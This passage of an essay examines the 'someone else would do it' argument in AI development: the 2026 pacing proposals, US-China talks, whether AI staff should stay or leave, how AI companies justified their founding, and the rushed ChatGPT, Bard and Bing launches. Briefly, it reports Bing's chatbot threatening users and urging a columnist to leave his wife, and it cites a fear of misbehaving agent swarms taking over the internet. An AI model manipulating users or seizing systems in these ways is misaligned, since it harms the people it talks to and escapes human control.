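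Verification would thus probably catch a large, fast project but miss a small, slow one. That may be enough for conditional restraint, which requires only that the parties have enough warning to respond, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would require much stronger verification.

### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of AI companies, warned that AI progress might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

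Amodei's September essay set out three steps. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees so that they could check whether the company kept its promises. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

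In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on AI improving itself
- a broader power to pace the frontier

Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is the "someone else" argument, which he now uses against stopping but not against slowing down.

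President Trump had already replied to the September essay. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he allowed that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. He also said that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Speaker Johnson warned against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Both men reduced the choice to going ahead or letting China catch up. Their argument has some force against a long American slowdown that China ignores, but not much against evaluators inside companies or a short wait between models.

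China's government was no keener, and dismissed the calls as coming from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Before the leaders met, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quoted George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group as saying that China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. A Hong Kong professor called Amodei's essay an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead. But the analyst Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, though the two countries had yet to agree on basics such as which models to test.

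### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the White House's account of both agreements (*Urgent*, 2026). Neither government set a limit on development or agreed to inspections. It was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue could not be allowed "to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

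Within days, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at home. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says its subjects include internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

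The talks with China went a little further in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. That same week, AsiaOne reports, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to chips. The United States was pursuing cooperation while restricting China's access to technology, which gave new evidence to Chinese officials who already suspected a plan to hold China back.

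### Which steps depend on China

| Step | Who has to act | Does it need China's agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside a company | One company | No |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | One company, or Congress for all American ones | No |
| Common limits for companies in democracies | Companies and their governments | No |
| Chip export controls | The United States and its allies | No |
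| Incident channel and shared testing methods | Both governments | Yes |
| Limits on training in both countries | Both governments, with inspectors | Yes |

Most of the proposals of 2026 therefore don't depend on China, and "China won't stop" is an objection to them only if they use up too much of the American lead. Evaluators need hardly slow a company. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is a more serious delay. Three consecutive 90-day waits would take nine months, longer than the three to eight months by which the best followers seem to trail. The loss would probably be smaller than that, because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from.

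American companies could not slow down for years on these terms unless China did too. *Pacing the Frontier* was right to ask for verification tools first, since neither government could check a promise from the other today. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute, *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, also calls for governments to design verification that works between rivals with little trust, and proposes starting a United Nations process on it before the next major leap in capability. Developing these tools does not commit anyone to slowing down, so even a government that expects China to cheat has little reason to refuse.

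## Whether "someone else would do it" excuses the person who does

A government can negotiate with its rival, inspect it or threaten it, but a scientist offered a job at a weapons laboratory can do little except accept or refuse. Suppose she knows that an equally qualified person will do the same work if she refuses. Accepting might then seem morally permissible.

Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything. Somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for the apartheid-era South African police, and few people would accept the excuse from either. Yet he thinks a consequentialist would find it very hard to refute if the act really changes nothing. He therefore spends most of his paper on whether claims that an act changes nothing are true.

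### Small differences

A gift that saves one person from starving makes a difference, however large the famine. People sometimes think such an act makes no difference because they mistakenly compare it with the size of the whole problem.

In other cases each act's effect is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. The bandits feel some guilt, so when they return a week later, each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody. But together they have again taken 10,000 beans, and every villager again goes hungry. Glover infers that where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as a fraction of the total harm rather than as zero.

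This doesn't settle the scientist's case. A bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean on every plate only if nobody takes his place, and the scientist has a replacement waiting.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks the question has to include everything that affects the result, so it becomes "what if every scientist took a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take?" The answer is then the same as for one scientist. Leaving out what other people will do can produce terrible advice, which could lead one nuclear-armed state to disarm alone and be destroyed.

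### Side effects and spirals

Glover's better objection is that taking the job has other effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other candidate might not have done. Her refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among her colleagues, whereas the other candidate, if rejected, would only have complained about the lack of jobs. If she accepts and plans to work slowly, she will have to deceive her employer for years, and she may become less honest in the rest of her life.

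Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. Resignations might spread the same way. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about the risks AI companies were taking. Joe Benton had left the company's safety team shortly before. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain himself more fully. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view. This is some evidence that one resignation encourages others to speak, but not that it encourages them to leave.

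It also counts against another of Glover's side effects, that a scientist who took the job would look like a hypocrite if she campaigned against it. The Anthropic staff may have been more convincing because they were criticising the industry that paid them.

Glover concedes that side effects can favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

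### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that this way of deciding left something out. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", he describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a post in chemical weapons research, which George opposes. The older man says that the laboratory will keep doing this research regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples who will push the research harder.

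The older chemist has a better argument than Glover's scientist, because he says the replacement would be worse. Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being, implies that George should obviously accept. Williams thinks many people would wonder whether that could be right at all.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses the job and the keener chemist makes a worse weapon, George's refusal gave that man the opportunity but did not make him take it. Williams makes the same point about an army captain who will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. If Jim refused and the captain said this left him no alternative, Williams writes, the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that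 phrase".

Williams also distrusts appeals to side effects. He suspects that people accept weak evidence for side effects that support the respectable answer, and he thinks George is too little known to influence many others. A utilitarian also can't give much weight to George's guilt, since by utilitarian standards he would have done nothing wrong. To follow utilitarian advice, George would have to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as merely an unpleasant feeling. Williams thinks George would then lose his integrity in the literal sense, because he would be cut off from his own moral convictions.

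Glover replies that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may decide, after thinking about medical research, that the reaction was excessive. He also worries that people who refuse to take part in evil whatever happens are protecting their own moral purity to the detriment of others. We may admire the character of a person who walks away, as Rotblat did from the Manhattan Project, but Glover warns that this does not prove the decision right.

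The disagreement matters most when the replacement would do far more harm. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die, whereas if George refuses, a more eager man does the research, and nobody knows how much worse the result will be. George can therefore reasonably act on his convictions. Integrity would be a much weaker reason to refuse if refusing would clearly lead to thousands of deaths, but the older chemist has offered no evidence of harm on that scale.

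### Can an act be wrong if it probably changes nothing?

Kagan argues that consequentialists can condemn acts that probably make no difference. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. On average, each purchase therefore causes one chicken to suffer.

Kagan's reply works only if a person's act has a real chance of triggering the harm. Suppose a weapons laboratory has 10 posts and 40 people are qualified to fill them. The first 30 refusals leave every post filled, and each further refusal leaves one more post empty. A qualified chemist who has no idea how many of the others will refuse has some chance of making a difference by refusing. If she knows that all of them are eager for the work, she has almost none, and Kagan's reply gives her no reason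 to refuse.

Tiefensee (2019) argues in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference* that people can be responsible for harm that would have happened without them. In her example, climate change begins once drivers emit 30 units of carbon dioxide. Charles emits 10 units, Elizabeth 15, Philip 20 and Harry 10. Charles says his driving makes no difference, since Elizabeth and Philip together emit 35. But Elizabeth can say the same, because Charles and Philip emit 30. Tiefensee considers it morally arbitrary to blame only some of the drivers, so either all four are responsible or none is.

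She concludes that all four are responsible. If only Charles and Philip drove, they would clearly be responsible, and she finds it implausible that this would change because Elizabeth and Harry drove too. Her argument depends on the premise that other people's similar acts cannot remove my responsibility. Kagan would not accept it as a consequentialist argument. He says that belonging to a group that causes harm does not show that my own act has any bad results.

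Tiefensee's drivers are all on the road at once, whereas only one chemist can fill George's post. If her premise is right, this difference weakens George's excuse, because the other chemist would not contribute to the harm once George takes the post. But her argument only gives George a reason to refuse, and he still has to weigh it against his children's needs.

Someone with a valid excuse may still owe something to the victims. Rendall (2015), in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, considers rich countries that say others would emit the carbon if they didn't. He argues that even if their emissions leave the victims no worse off, these countries profit at the victims' expense and ought to compensate them, preferably by acting vigorously against climate change. By the same reasoning, a scientist paid to build a weapon that someone else would have built anyway would owe compensation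 to its victims.

### Partial replacement

An employer can rarely replace someone immediately with an identical worker. It may have to search for months, accept someone less able or offer higher pay. Higher pay attracts people from other jobs but also leads employers to create slightly fewer positions.

In a simple competitive market, the effect of one refusal depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. If one person withdraws, the number of people employed falls by

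employers' response ÷ (workers' response + employers' response).

Workers' response is the percentage change in the number of workers when pay rises by 1 per cent, and employers' response is the percentage change in the number of posts. If workers' response is 2 and employers' is 0.5, one refusal reduces the workforce by a fifth of a worker. If training takes so long that workers' response is only 0.5, one refusal reduces it by half a worker.

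The quality of the replacement matters too. Suppose an engineer's work would do 100 units of harm a year. If she refuses, the company takes three months to fill her post, and the new engineer does 90 per cent as much work. In the last column, he is also less careful, so the same amount of work does 20 per cent more harm.

| Harm | She takes the job | Equally careful replacement | Less careful replacement |
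|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 67.5 | 81 |
| Each later year | 100 | 90 | 108 |
| Total over four years | 400 | 337.5 | 405 |

If the replacement is equally careful, her refusal prevents about a sixth of the harm. If he is less careful, her refusal slightly reduces the harm over three years but slightly increases it over four. Her next job could easily matter more than these differences. If she spent the four years on work that prevented 10 units of harm a year, refusing would prevent 35 units on balance, even with the less careful replacement.

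High pay suggests that someone is hard to replace. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers were getting pay packages of up to $10 million. A company would be unlikely to pay that much if the next applicant were nearly as good. But a researcher who leaves one AI company for another mostly moves the work rather than stopping it, and a company that replaces someone by hiring from a competitor leaves the competitor short a researcher.

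### Should AI staff stay or leave?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he regretted his life's work. According to Fortune (2023), he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Somebody else would usually have made a given discovery eventually, so the strength of this excuse depends on how much later. Neural networks were unfashionable for much of Hinton's career, so few people could have replaced him and the delay might have been long. But he had much less reason to foresee the danger than someone who joins an AI company today.

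Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, now urges AI company staff who prioritize safety to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he used to play down the risks so he could keep doing work he loved. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, but he thinks their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely.

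An employee could agree with all of that and still believe someone worse would take her place. Benton says many safety researchers face a dilemma. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, but if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, saw a kind of fatalism among colleagues who had accepted the race and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

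Bengio's best answer is that people who leave can do something more useful. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore also recruiting when he makes this argument. Benton left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite move, from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that the technology Anthropic is building destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building it safely. He joined anyway, to help decide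 what character and values Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should have.

Carlsmith grants that a new employee, by default, strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. But he thinks one person's work can have the opposite effect, so working even for a harmful organisation can sometimes be right. This defence suits some jobs much better than others. A careful person who tests models for danger may find problems that a careless one would miss. An engineer who makes models more capable has fewer chances to use that care, and if she is unusually talented, she speeds up the work more than her replacement would.

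Replacement also reduces the good that a careful employee does. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent. If so, the person who would have had his job might have been just as careful, and his contribution would be smaller than it looks. A less careful replacement is more likely at a company that few safety researchers want to join.

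People are also poor judges of whether they are better than their replacements, especially when they have a financial interest in believing they are. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, one reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic, since he could lose a lot of money if he concluded that a model was unsafe. Another Anthropic employee answered that the shares hardly affected his own judgement, and that his colleagues and his secure, high-status job probably biased him more. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family.

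Someone who stays can guard against this bias by deciding in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith arranged to publish freely, except that he needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there. He regards losing the ability to write as a strong reason to leave. An employee could also write down what she expects to change within a year, such as getting the company to run a test it otherwise wouldn't, and ask an outsider to judge whether it happened.

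Employees can also do more as a group than alone. A company can replace one senior researcher, with some difficulty, but would struggle to replace a hundred in the same month. Staff could promise to resign only if a certain number of colleagues did too, so that nobody gave up a job for nothing. If they all worked for one company, its competitors might hire them and gain the lead. The promise would do more to slow the race if it covered staff at several companies and they agreed not to take similar jobs elsewhere.

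## How AI companies justified their founding

A researcher who distrusts an AI company can also start a competing one. The founders of the five companies below all set out to build very advanced AI while warning that it was dangerous. The third column lists the premises that each company's justification depended on most.

| Company | Danger the founders named | Main premises | What they promised or obtained |
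|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Unsafe AGI, from no particular rival | 3 | An ethics board and no military use, as terms of its sale to Google |
| OpenAI (2015) | Google and DeepMind | 1 and 3 | To share AI widely, and later to help a safer project that was close to AGI |
| Anthropic (2021) | Careless development across the industry | 1, 3 and 4 | To build carefully and publish safety methods for others to copy |
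| xAI (2023) | OpenAI and Google | 1 and 5 | An AI devoted to finding the truth |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Commercial pressure on AI companies | 4 | To sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence |

### DeepMind and the terms of its sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London when few researchers would admit to working on AGI. Legg said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. The founders' case depended on who should build AGI once it became possible, rather than on the threat of an imminent competitor, because nobody was close to building it.

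Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. It agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never published the names of the board's members, and by several accounts the board met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more independence, and Google ended those talks in 2021. After selling the company, they could do little to enforce the terms except threaten to resign.

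### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

Tom's Hardware says DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for OpenAI's founding, and the founders' emails support this. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects messages from Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and from OpenAI's website. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf.

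Altman's email contains premises 1 and 3 but not premise 2. He considered whether the world could stop AI development, but not whether a second well-funded laboratory would speed it up. He also didn't explain why Google would be worse. Musk gave a reason the following February, when he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

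Musk thought DeepMind probably had a more than 10 per cent chance of succeeding within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. American planners had taken a similar approach to Soviet missiles. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Google was a real and well-funded rival, so premise 1 was sounder than when applied to Germany in 1944, but the founders had little evidence that Google was close to succeeding.

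OpenAI's founders hoped to prevent a monopoly by spreading the technology. One of them, Greg Brockman, suggested in March 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could restrain any one bad actor. Dario Amodei gave a reason to doubt this in a January 2026 essay. AI companies use similar training methods, so their systems could all go wrong in the same way.

In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought it was fine not to share the science, though sharing it helped recruitment for the time being. OpenAI's founders had therefore considered the part of premise 2 about helping rivals, and planned to address it later.

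OpenAI's founders soon began to fear one another. In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit arm, Sutskever wrote to him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." In the same email, which is among the court exhibits at Tech Emails, Sutskever objected that Musk's terms could let Musk himself become a dictator. Musk left the board the following year. Premise 3 requires agreement on who "we" are, and the founders couldn't agree on that.

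### What became of OpenAI's promises

According to material OpenAI has published, Altman told Musk in November 2015 that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Both men were to sit on that board. The rule would have protected the public only as long as the board was willing to block its own company's releases.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise addressed the worry about racing by committing OpenAI to let another project lead. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, so it could keep competing by finding fault with a rival's values.

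In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI repeated its promise to step aside and pointed to a second safeguard, a cap on shareholders' earnings, which it removed when it restructured in 2025. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 leave out the promise, although the Charter was still on the company's website that June. OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the promise. By 2026 there was at least one plausible candidate for it to step aside for, since Anthropic presented itself as the careful company and its chief executive thought AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners might be only a year or two away.

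The original fear of a monopoly has lasted better. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) opens by warning that a small group could hold the power in future. In a blog post that month, quoted by Euronews, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said nobody should have the ring.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he had long been haunted by whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how people built AI. His "Race to the Top" means showing that careful practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

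In his 2015 email, Altman wanted to beat Google, whereas Amodei's plan could work even if Anthropic never finished first. The plan relies only on a weak form of premise 1, that several companies will build powerful AI anyway. But it also needs Anthropic to make its rivals safer by enough to outweigh the danger of speeding them up.

Musk registered xAI in March 2023. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that he also signed an open letter that month calling for a pause on the most powerful AI. When he launched the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic. He accused OpenAI, which he had helped to found, of having become a closed, profit-seeking company, and complained that Google cared too little about safety. His own safety plan was to build an AI so curious about the universe that it would find people too interesting to destroy. The plan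 was a weak reason for adding another competitor, because curiosity doesn't prevent harm, as human experiments on mice show. xAI registered as a benefit corporation, which has to consider the public good as well as profit, but had given up that status by May 2024.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. In June he and two others announced Safe Superintelligence. They named no rival, but they promised to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure by making superintelligence their first and only product. They also planned to advance its abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A company with no products has no reason to rush a launch, but it could still rush to reach superintelligence first. It also needs investors, and Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion from them that September.

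### Did the founders foresee the crowd or create it?

In their early emails, Musk and Altman treated DeepMind as the competitor that mattered. Amodei told ChinaTalk that by early 2025, three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. Of those who founded AI companies after OpenAI, only Musk, at xAI, blamed existing companies by name. Anthropic's founders were less direct, but they left OpenAI to do the work differently.

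The founders were right that others would try to build AI. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding for OpenAI, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Google researchers later invented the transformer, and Chinese companies had their own reasons to want AI. Several companies would probably be building powerful AI today even if OpenAI had never existed.

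OpenAI's founders also increased the number of competitors. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each had a founder who had worked at OpenAI or helped to start it. OpenAI trained people, attracted investors and showed that a new company could compete with Google. Its founders may also have slowed Google a little by hiring researchers it wanted, as Google's DeepMind evidently feared. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Over time, though, high pay and visible success drew many more people into the field.

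Amodei and his co-founders also helped to spread the method. In his January essay, Amodei calls the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple" and gives this as a reason why nobody can stop it. He also says he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably with more computing power and training. They published much of that work in 2020, while at OpenAI. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar results in 2017, so others would probably have worked out the formula anyway, but the 2020 work gave investors and rivals a reason to trust it sooner.

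The founders foresaw that several companies would build AI, but they probably caused much of the competition and some of the speed of development. This matters for safety even if AGI was inevitable, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster.

### Amodei in January and in September

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, and that if one company did not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". In a September essay he wrote that the industry had to slow down, though the two essays have more in common than this suggests.

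| Question | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI development stop? | No | No |
| What can one company do alone? | Very little about the pace | Admit outside evaluators, but limits on pace need coordination |
| Can democracies slow down? | Slightly, if chip controls give them a buffer | Yes, by as much as they lead |
| Can authoritarian states join in? | He sees no way to persuade them to stop | Governments should try to coordinate with them |
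| Should democracies stay ahead? | Yes | Yes |

The length of delay Amodei hoped for hardly changed. In January he hoped that chip controls would hold autocracies back by a few years, and that democracies could spend some of this time on safety. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei's condition that any slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, and objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

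He mainly changed his view of the danger of going at full speed, raising his estimate of the harm in premise 4. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet.

He also gave a new reason for premise 5, that a slower pace would do better. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, researchers could make use of the extra time.

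Amodei keeps premise 1 in both essays. He still expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI if democracies stop, and he still doesn't ask Anthropic to slow down much on its own. Premise 3 is also unchanged. He says little about premise 2 in the September essay, although in November he conceded that a leading company speeds up the field.

The change was also more gradual than the two essays make it look. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, records that Amodei signed the July statement on preparing to pace AI research and that Anthropic endorsed it. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, fairly describes the September essay as a shift in position but Anthropic's unilateral steps as modest.

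The response tested the claim that other companies would carry on. Within hours Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and said of outside evaluators, "we will do the same". Musk posted "Dario is right", and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he repeated his claim that AGI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This suggests that rivals were more open to slowing down than the January essay implied. But agreeing took little effort, and Grech pointed out on 17 September that neither man had defended the idea since President Trump rejected it. Predicting that nobody else will slow down can also help make it true, especially when the prediction comes from the head of a leading company.

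Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei should have gone further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland thus accepts that a determined rival could justify building, but wants to find out first whether China is one.

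### Does a place at the frontier buy influence?

The best reply to critics of Anthropic's founding is that Anthropic has changed how other companies behave. If OpenAI and Google were going to build powerful AI anyway, a careful competitor could give them better methods and embarrass them if they ignored those methods. It could also tell lawmakers which rules are practical.

Some evidence supports this. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers according to written principles, and Amodei says that other companies have adopted parts of it. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, it called this the first policy of its kind and noted that more than 16 frontier companies had since committed to safety plans. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside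 evaluators is even clearer evidence, because he was responding directly to Anthropic's commitment and did so on the same day.

It is harder to show that these gains required a new frontier company. METR, the independent evaluator, helped develop the idea behind the 2023 policy, and governments gathered the companies' commitments before a summit in Seoul. Anthropic's example probably made the idea easier to accept by showing that a commercial developer could adopt it, although companies can publish such plans without letting them restrict their work much.

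The record on law is mixed as well. Anthropic endorsed the 2025 Californian law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. But Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that the company had earlier used its preference for narrow rules against SB 1047, a Californian bill he considered remarkably narrow already. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously favoured the amended version, which the governor vetoed. Five years at the frontier had given Amodei an audience but had led to little federal law. He wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation.

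Karpf doubts that the influence serves the public. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to commercial ambition, and that Amodei favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage. A rule that slows everyone does help the leader stay ahead, but it could still be a good rule. Karpf argues more convincingly that Anthropic's evaluators lack the power of bank supervisors, because the law puts supervisors in banks, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in. He adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply.

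Anthropic's influence must also be weighed against the competition it creates. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the "race to the top", and that this encourages others to join both races. He considers the company's record mixed on choices that cost it money. He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works, though less powerfully. Influence is therefore a better argument for staying close to the frontier than for pushing it forward.

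OpenAI used the same defence before Anthropic existed. Its 2018 Charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. By 2021, some of its staff had left to start Anthropic on much the same reasoning. Any founder who believes they would be more careful than the current leaders can use that reasoning to start another company, which adds a competitor whether or not the founder is right.

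## Decisions to release AI products because a competitor will

Once an AI company exists, its managers face the argument again whenever a model is nearly ready to sell. If they spend three more months testing it, a competitor may release a similar one first. They fear losing customers, investors and staff rather than losing a war.

Premise 1 is usually strong in this version, because the rival is a known company with its own product and managers find out within months whether they guessed its plans right. Premise 2 is usually weak, because companies watch each other's launches and hurry to respond. Premise 3 is the biggest problem, because a company that loses customers loses money, but the public is worse off only if those customers switch to something more dangerous. To claim that an early launch serves the public, a manager has to add that the company will use its income or influence to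 make AI safer. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar argument to justify working at the frontier.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while it was preparing a stronger model, GPT-4. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's leaders feared a rival would release a chatbot first, so staff prepared one based on an older model in about two weeks. A million people signed up within five days of its release.

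Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the public. In December 2022 its leaders told staff that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. That month, according to the New York Times, management declared a "code red". By January Google was planning to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and had created a faster route through its ethics reviews.

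Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. "The race starts today," said Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

Both products soon went wrong. In Google's advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, though another telescope had taken it in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready.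 She said she had passed their concerns to senior managers, who approved a limited launch.

The damage was mostly embarrassment, and Microsoft contained the worst of it within days. Defenders of early release say that the public finds faults that testers miss, and Bing did behave worst in long conversations, which Microsoft had not fully anticipated. This is a good defence when early failures are small and easy to reverse, but it doesn't cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

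Premise 2 was false in this case, since ChatGPT made Google hurry. Being late also hurt Google less than its managers had feared. By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 was such a strong competitor that Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, which released GPT-5.2 about ten days later.

### Shorter testing in 2025

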